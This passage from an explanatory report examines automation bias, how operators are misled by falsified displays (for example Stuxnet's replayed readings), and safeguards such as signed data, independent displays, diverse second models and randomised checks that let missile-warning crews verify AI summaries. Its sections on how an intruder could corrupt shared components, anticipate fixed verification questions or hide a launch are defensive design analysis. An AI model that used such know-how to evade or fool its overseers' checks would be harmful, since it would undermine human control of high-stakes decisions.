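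Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computer screens in place of most dials. When explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had never appeared. An investigator who asks a deceived crew what the other instruments showed may therefore get a sincere but false answer. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers tried to create that feeling by varying how accountable they held the pilots, but this had no significant effect on performance.

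Adding a second person doesn't reliably help. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no less likely to miss events, probably because advice gives a trained person something to check and silence doesn't. Alberdi (2009), who reviewed errors made with alerting systems, likewise argues that training does not address every cause.

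### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft in seven to ten seconds each, then usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. People could then change their answer, and they did 23 percent of the time.

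After controlling for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a middling AI background changed 25 percent of their answers on AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey of the public. The table covers the easier rounds in which the advice came from an AI.

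| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets resisted bad advice much better than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training helped, but they did not test this. The cadets also knew the aircraft better, whereas the public's practice score was barely above guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers did not test errors of omission.

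The rates at which both groups rejected good advice, shown in the last row, are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials. The study counts 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. It counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would therefore be counted as rejecting correct advice.

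The experiment also tested a simple confidence label. Some people read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that testing was still under way. The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers after the stronger label and 4.6 percent after the weaker one. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both labels, so the stronger label did not mean better advice, and the cadets had no way to find that out. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-placed trust, but that would require the label to be true. A warning crew would be in the same position as the cadets if nobody had compared its software's confidence score with the software's actual record.

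### Professionals shown false readings

The closest experiments to Natanz put trained operators in front of falsified process data. They are few and very small.

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) had two licensed reactor operators work through faults in a simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. In four of the scenarios, the displays showed normal readings while the plant was losing coolant. Two of those involved a stuck-open relief valve, the fault that began the Three Mile Island accident.

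The operators kept the reactor's core cooled every time. They noticed that some readings did not fit what they had just done to the plant, and after one scenario they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. One scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island. They said their job was to follow procedures and make the plant safe, and that diagnosis normally comes later.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one crew in what the researchers call a pilot study. The plant's automatic safety systems also activated during some scenarios, so the false readings had evidently not disabled them. At Natanz, by contrast, the control program received the same false values as the staff. Lee, Song and colleagues (2022) argue in *Development of a method for securing the operator's situation awareness* that existing emergency procedures are insufficient for handling deliberate interference.

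A Norwegian pilot study at the Halden reactor laboratory used frozen pressure readings to hide an attack on a simulated plant's turbine controls. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) reports that the operator, who knew how the reactor normally behaved, realised something was wrong but did not suspect an attack. Existing safety procedures were again enough to bring the plant to a safe state.

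Air traffic controllers were also slow to suspect an intruder. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which five licensed controllers saw increasingly strange radar pictures. In the third of four scenarios, the altitudes of three aircraft were clearly wrong. The controllers did not suspect an attack until the last scenario, in which aircraft jumped backwards, one appeared twice, and the intruders put their own message on the display.

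This fits what happened at the smaller Polish heat plant, where staff blamed a contractor when an intruder stopped their turbine. Assuming a fault first is usually sensible, because faults are far more common than attacks. Reactor crews in the United States and Sweden told Nystad that they would do this too.

### Too much suspicion

After learning that there might be an attack, the operator at Halden began to doubt other information too. Nystad does not report any harm from this, but an intruder who falsifies one reading and then lets the crew find out could make them distrust true readings.

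In a later Norwegian experiment, eight reactor operators each faced four faults that could have been technical or malicious. Nystad's team warned them of a possible attack before the last two. The operators raised the possibility of an attack four times in the 16 runs after the warning and never in the 16 before it. Their ratings of workload, confidence and understanding did not change significantly. The warning seems to have made them somewhat more alert without confusing them. But the warned runs always came last, so the earlier faults alone may have made the operators suspicious.

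People can also suspect a display that is accurate. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced Swedish controllers report attacks on simulated aircraft, about a third of which behaved falsely. Controllers gained points for correct reports and lost points for missed attacks and wrong reports. The average score was −391 in the first measured run and −199 in the next, after a training video, and nobody scored above zero in either run.

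Under the published scoring rules, missed attacks alone could not have pushed a score below −100, so the controllers must have made many wrong reports. Hagl and colleagues do not say how many of these flagged a genuine aircraft and how many mislabeled a real attack. Seven of the eight controllers improved, but the study had no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear whether the video or practice was responsible.

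Outside the laboratory, both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in two accidents, partly because their automated identification systems failed and their crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

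Frequent alarms create a different problem, because they make ignoring a warning look like good judgement. If a system gives one false alarm a month and a real attack comes once in 30 years, an officer who dismisses every alarm will be right 360 times out of 361. At Three Mile Island, a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The hot pipe was similar, in that a true warning had lasted so long that operators had come to treat it as normal.

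American warning crews do not seem to have reached this point in June 1980. Bomber crews started their engines after the second false attack warning in four days, just as they had after the first.

### What this means for AI summaries

Participants in these experiments were not asked to compare a written summary with its sources, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI summaries. An invented statement in a summary works like wrong advice, and a report that the summary leaves out works like an alarm that never sounds. People are worse at catching the second kind of error, and training helps less with it. Omissions were also more common than invented statements in the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked.

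Citations let a reader check a summary's sentences against their sources, but they don't help the reader notice a report that the summary left out. To find it, the reader would have to go through the original reports, as officials eventually did with the intelligence on the Chinese ship.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

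Better software may also lead people to check less. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of automation research, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who read a summary that has been right every day for a year have good reason to stop opening the sources.

### How much applies to a warning crew?

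Results from students and the public may not apply to professionals, so the NRC followed three large experiments on novices doing control-room tasks with a fourth on formerly licensed operators. Warning crews know their equipment and practise for attacks, which should help them as knowledge and practice helped the reactor operators. But training mainly prepares people for the events it includes. *Evolution of the HSSL at INL*, a history of the Idaho simulator, says that operators before Three Mile Island had too little simulator practice with abnormal events.

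Real experience cannot fill that gap, because no crew has ever seen a mass missile attack. Hagl's simulator falsified about one aircraft in three, and one of the controllers said it was hard to stay vigilant at work because such situations almost never happen. A warning crew would go much longer without a false display, and then perhaps see one.

The crew would also have very little time. Operators at Davis-Besse took about 20 minutes to isolate a stuck valve, most of an intercontinental missile's flight time, and operators at Three Mile Island took longer than the whole flight. The warning crews in 1979 and 1980 needed only minutes to recognize the false alarms, mainly because they already had direct sensor displays.

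Reactor operators can also make a plant safe without knowing which of their readings are true. They follow the procedure, cool the core and diagnose the problem later. A warning crew can't put off the diagnosis, because that is its job. Waiting is safe if the attack is false, but if it is real, waiting uses up the time leaders have to respond.

The warning crews' good record covers only false reports of an attack, which gave them something to check. If a display hid a real launch, crews would have no alert to investigate, and in the flight experiments neither training nor a second crew member helped people catch events that the machine failed to report.

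## What would let a warning crew check what it is shown?

A warning crew can check a screen only against a source that the same fault or intruder has not changed. Several safeguards could let crews make that check within a minute or two, though each would miss some false displays. American rules call for independent displays in the control rooms of nuclear power plants, but no published rule requires them for missile-warning crews. Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons cover human control but not access to raw data.

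### Direct displays, telephone calls and lamps

Displays fed directly by the sensors, like those that exposed the false attack of 1979, can reveal false data only if it originates in equipment they bypass. They would not reveal a false report created in the satellites' ground station, because that station feeds them too.

A telephone call to a radar site bypasses more of the chain, if the caller asks the right question. Someone who is asked "Do you see missiles?" will probably look at a screen, which may run the same infected software as the screens in the command post. It is better to ask what the radar receiver is picking up before the tracking computer processes it. The call must also use a line outside the warning network, and both ends need an agreed way to prove who they are. One call might take a minute or two, and NORAD's practice of calling many sites at once keeps the total close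 to that.

The person at the site needs something trustworthy to look at. A hard-wired indicator is a lamp or needle connected to an instrument with no software in between, so an intruder cannot change it from a keyboard. It can show at a glance that a receiver is picking up strong echoes, but it cannot count missiles or plot their paths. It can also mislead if it is wired to the wrong signal, as the lamp at Three Mile Island was. And it works only inside one building, so it would help a distant command post mainly by letting the radar staff give a better answer when the post telephones.

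### Signed data

A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a piece of data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm in a fraction of a second that the data came from that device and that nobody has altered it since. If each program that later handles the data adds a signed note of what it did, the crew has a record of where the data came from and how it was processed.

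A signed record of each report's origin would expose reports that an intruder forged or altered on the way to the crew. It would keep an "exercise" label attached to a simulated strike, if the label is part of the signed record. It would also show when three reports that seem to confirm each other all come from one original.

But a signature only protects a reading after the device signs it. Suppose the controllers at Natanz had signed every pressure reading before sending it to the operators' screens. Stuxnet was running inside the controllers, so they would have signed its 21-second recording too, and the operators would have seen false readings with valid signatures and current timestamps.

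If each gauge had signed every reading along with the time it was taken, Stuxnet could not have put a new time on an old reading without the gauge's key. The replayed readings would have arrived with timestamps up to two hours old. A gauge that measured the pressure wrongly would still have signed the wrong number.

| Where the false value enters | If the sensor signs | If only the processing centre signs |
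|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | Not caught | Not caught |
| In the computer at the sensor site | Caught | Not caught |
| On the link to the centre | Caught | Not caught |
| In the centre's computers | Caught, if the crew's console compares the result with the signed readings | Not caught |
| On the link to the crew | Caught, with the same comparison | Caught |

Checking a valid signature takes the crew no noticeable time. A failed signature is harder to deal with, because the cause may be an intruder or a radar with an expired key. If the software discarded every report that failed the check, an intruder could hide a real launch by corrupting the signature on its report. The console should instead show the report and mark it as unverified.

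### From the summary back to its sources

An AI summary could link each statement to its source report. Opening a link takes seconds, and reading a short report takes perhaps half a minute. Checking the sources would expose invented or exaggerated statements, or a model that someone had tampered with. Links in the report on the Chinese ship might have let its first readers find the error.

The link from a summary to its original data must not pass through the software that wrote the summary. An intruder who controlled that software could present altered data as the original, just as Stuxnet gave engineers cleaned copies of a controller's program. The console should therefore fetch the original data from a separate store and check its signature.

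The console could also reveal omissions by showing how many reports have arrived from each sensor and how many of them the summary used. A line such as "northern radar: 6 received, 0 used" would take a few seconds to read and would give the crew a reason to look at the unused reports. None of this helps if the original reports are false.

### A second model

A second model could catch the first one's mistakes, but only if the two tend to make different ones. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which the regulator's staff use to review digital safety systems, lists the conditions under which duplicate systems can fail together: identical designs, identical copies of software, and dependencies between the systems that nobody has noticed. Two summarisers built on one commercial model would meet at least one of these conditions, even if different agencies had given them different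 names.

Separate inputs matter as much as separate software. One model could read only satellite data and the other only radar data, and the crew would see the two results separately. The second model could also be replaced by a simple program that checks whether each reported track is physically possible for a missile, which would have less in common with the first model than another language model would.

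The two can run at the same time, so the crew loses no time if they agree. A disagreement may take minutes to resolve, because the crew has to go to the sources to choose between two confidently worded texts.

### What is agreement worth?

Suppose two sources are each wrong once in 1,000 checks and always agree when both are wrong. If their faults are independent, they agree on a wrong answer once in a million checks (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

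Now suppose that 5 percent of each source's faults come from something both sources share, such as a clock, a software library or a processing computer. Such a fault makes both sources wrong together in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of checks, or once in 20,000. Independent faults still coincide about once in 1.1 million checks, which barely changes the total. With one check a day, the crew would see a false agreement about once in 55 years, compared with once in 2,700 years if all the faults were independent.

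| Arrangement (illustrative) | False agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sources, nothing shared | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two sources, 5 percent of faults shared | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Three sources, the same 5 percent shared by all | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Two sources, 1 percent of faults shared | About 1 in 91,000 |

The third source adds almost nothing, because it fails along with the others. Separating the sources properly helps far more than adding another one. But the 5 percent figure is invented, and nobody can measure it well for real software. According to the NRC guidance, the likelihood of shared software faults "cannot be predicted through traditional design analysis methods".

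### Why an attacker has no failure rate

The figure of 1 in 20,000 applies only to faults that occur at random. Nineteen in 20 of those affect a part that only one source uses, so the other source can expose them. An intruder would target the shared part instead, and if they got control of it, both sources would be wrong together every time.

An intruder can also wait for a crisis, much as Stuxnet waited for the cascades to settle, whereas a random fault is most likely to occur on an ordinary day, when the crew has no reason to expect an attack. A million correct checks are good evidence that the equipment rarely fails, but the results would be the same if an intruder were already inside and waiting.

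An analyst can still estimate how likely a particular intruder is to break into a particular computer. That estimate depends on the defences and the intruder's skill, so the equipment's reliability record doesn't improve it. The estimate also goes out of date when the intruder learns something new.

The more useful approach is to assume that a shared part is supplying false data and work out what the crew would still see. The NRC allows something similar for design defects, where an analyst may set the probability of a shared fault at 1 and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. A warning centre could do the same for each of its shared computers, networks and suppliers. If any one of them could give the crew false data with no evidence to contradict it, the centre has a weakness, however rarely that part breaks down.

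### Drills with false displays

Trainers can test a crew's checks by putting a false picture on its screens and seeing whether the checks expose it, and how quickly. Drills take up training hours but no time during an alert, and practice should make the calls faster. The drills need to include a simulated launch that the screens don't show, since the experiments on checking suggest that people are worst at noticing an event that a machine fails to report.

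A perfect score in a small number of drills is weak evidence that a crew can reliably catch false displays. A crew that would catch 86 percent of them in the long run, and so miss about one in seven, still has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 20 in a set of 20 drills.

Crews that know a drill is coming will look harder than usual. Surprise drills on the live consoles would solve this but could repeat the accident of 1979. To avoid that, trainers would need separate consoles that look the same as the live ones, with the exercise label inside every signed record. Too many drills could also teach crews to distrust true readings, as the Swedish controllers may have done.

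### What nuclear plants must have

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its policy on shared software faults in nuclear power plants in 1993 and revised it in 2023. Veil (2023) sent the new wording to the NRC's reactor staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. A company that wants to install a digital safety system must look for faults that could disable several parts of it together. It must show that the plant can prevent or withstand each fault, or that the fault adds little risk. Otherwise it must provide a different means of doing the same job.

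The policy also requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the new system and unlikely to fail with it. NRC reviewers check that this minimum set of displays and controls covers the most important functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping enough water in the reactor. They also check that the operators have procedures and training for using them.

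This policy is the clearest public model for a warning crew because it starts from the few things operators must know and works back to the equipment. It has limits, though. Veil notes that the independent displays need not be hard-wired, and a company may propose another approach if the plant is just as safe. The policy also addresses design defects, not intruders, which the NRC covers under separate security rules.

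Independent systems have drawbacks too. *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a 2018 study by Thomas and Scarola for Idaho National Laboratory, described the approval of digital controls as a major impediment to replacing old analogue equipment and singled out shared faults as a difficult issue. Some in the industry add that every extra system brings more complexity and maintenance, which can itself be a safety problem.

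The NRC is now relying more on probabilities. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, a new reactor licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026 makes estimates of accident risk central even to security planning. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a much larger proposal, issued in July, would offer risk-based alternatives to long-standing requirements, and that the NRC hopes to consider a final version around the end of the year. Relying on probabilities may be sensible for pumps and valves, but it could weaken protection against intruders if planners treated intrusion as another kind of equipment failure.

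In cyber-informed engineering, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory has helped develop, engineers start with the worst physical outcome and assume that a skilled intruder can get into the digital system. They then look for a safeguard that the intruder cannot change through that system, such as a mechanical valve that opens under pressure whatever the controller commands.

Designers of missile-warning systems could also assume that someone has already broken into the fusion computer, and give the crew a source that the computer cannot alter. But a warning centre has no obvious counterpart to the plant engineer's best protection, a device that prevents the damage even if everyone is deceived, because the harm there would come from a person's decision.

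### Do the rules require raw data or only a human decision?

The American pledge on AI in nuclear command covers actions that inform the President's decisions as well as the final order. In a 2025 statement to the Senate, General Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use (quoted in Hays, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

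The pledge's word "informing" should cover the people who prepare a warning. But an officer who reads an AI summary, believes it and passes it up the chain is still a human in the loop, and the pledge does not address whether that officer can open the underlying data.

Congress has come no closer to addressing this in law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions verifying messages from command authorities and requiring human action to carry out an order. Both concern instructions from the President rather than incoming warnings.

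A Senate draft of the 2027 defence act comes closest to a data requirement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would make the Pentagon give "adequate monitoring data" to the people who supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, and set up a central record of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

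"Adequate monitoring data" probably means information about what the machine is doing, such as which target it has selected, although a court or an inspector could perhaps stretch it to include the sensor reports behind a warning. Under the narrower reading, a system could meet the requirement by showing the crew its own conclusions in great detail, without those reports.

The draft is not law either. The committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, both chambers still had to pass their own versions, agree on a compromise and send it to the President. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong protections in the act.

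Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, but did not mention what operators can see.

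ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by an advocacy group, describes a provision that has intelligence agencies document the limits, testing and data provenance of AI systems they use. Officials can use this documentation to see where a system's data came from, but it does not necessarily let someone reading a report trace a particular sentence to its source. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence act, some of which order the Pentagon to write standards for its own use of AI. Those standards could include a requirement for raw data.

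The directives for certifying nuclear command systems may already include such a check, but Hays notes that they are classified. Certification is meant to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intend, without error or ambiguity, and today's main warning satellites have been certified. He adds that the military is fielding newer sensor networks faster than officials can settle how to certify them, and that some of these networks may feed nuclear warning without certification.

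Procedure may matter more than law here. In 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's reports against the direct sensor data. It needed no legislation to do this, though a command can drop such an instruction just as easily.

### Is there time to check?

One objection is that nobody can read raw infrared or radar data in the minutes available. Satellites measure heat and radars pick up echoes, and it takes a computer to turn either into a missile track. A missile from a nearby submarine might land in less than the six minutes that officers took to dismiss the 1979 false alarm.

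This is a good argument against expecting the crew to redo the computer's work. But the officers of 1979 did not redo it, because they only needed to know whether the sensors had detected any launches. If even one source that should have detected a reported attack clearly shows no sign of it, that is enough to cast doubt on the report, so a crew can check a good deal by asking a few questions that its commanders have chosen in advance.

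| Question | False picture it could expose | Time (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the direct satellite display agree with the summary? | One created in fusion or by the AI model | 10 seconds |
| Do the original reports carry an exercise or test label? | A leaked simulation | 10 seconds |
| Does a radar site's own receiver show the missiles? | One created after the receiver | 1 to 2 minutes |
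| Has a radar of a different type seen what it should see by now? | One created in the satellite system | Seconds, once the missiles should be in view |

Different officers can ask these questions at the same time while the senior commanders join the conference call, so the checks need not add much delay. The last question has to wait until the missiles, if real, would be in radar view.

AI could also give some of the time back. Saltini and colleagues expect software that combines sensors to confirm threats faster, and Hays thinks that clearer warning could leave leaders more time to confer. A crew that gains three minutes from faster processing could spend two of them on checks, but commanders could just as well respond by asking for a decision sooner.

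An intruder who learns a short, fixed list of questions can prepare the answers. The crew could instead draw its questions at random from a longer list. As with a watermark, the intruder could not predict them. Suppose the list has 20 questions and the intruder has falsified the answers to 15. If the crew asks three at random, the chance that the intruder is ready for all of them is about 40 percent. If it asks five, the chance falls to about 19 percent.

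Crews would ask all of these questions only after an alarm, so the questions would not expose a hidden launch. To find one, crews would have to check their screens when nothing seems to be happening. Rockets carry satellites into orbit several times a week, often from announced sites at announced times, and a crew could confirm that each launch appears on its console. This check would take no time from an alert and would reveal a frozen feed or a blind sensor. It would not reveal an intruder who let every satellite launch appear and was waiting to hide one particular missile from the display.
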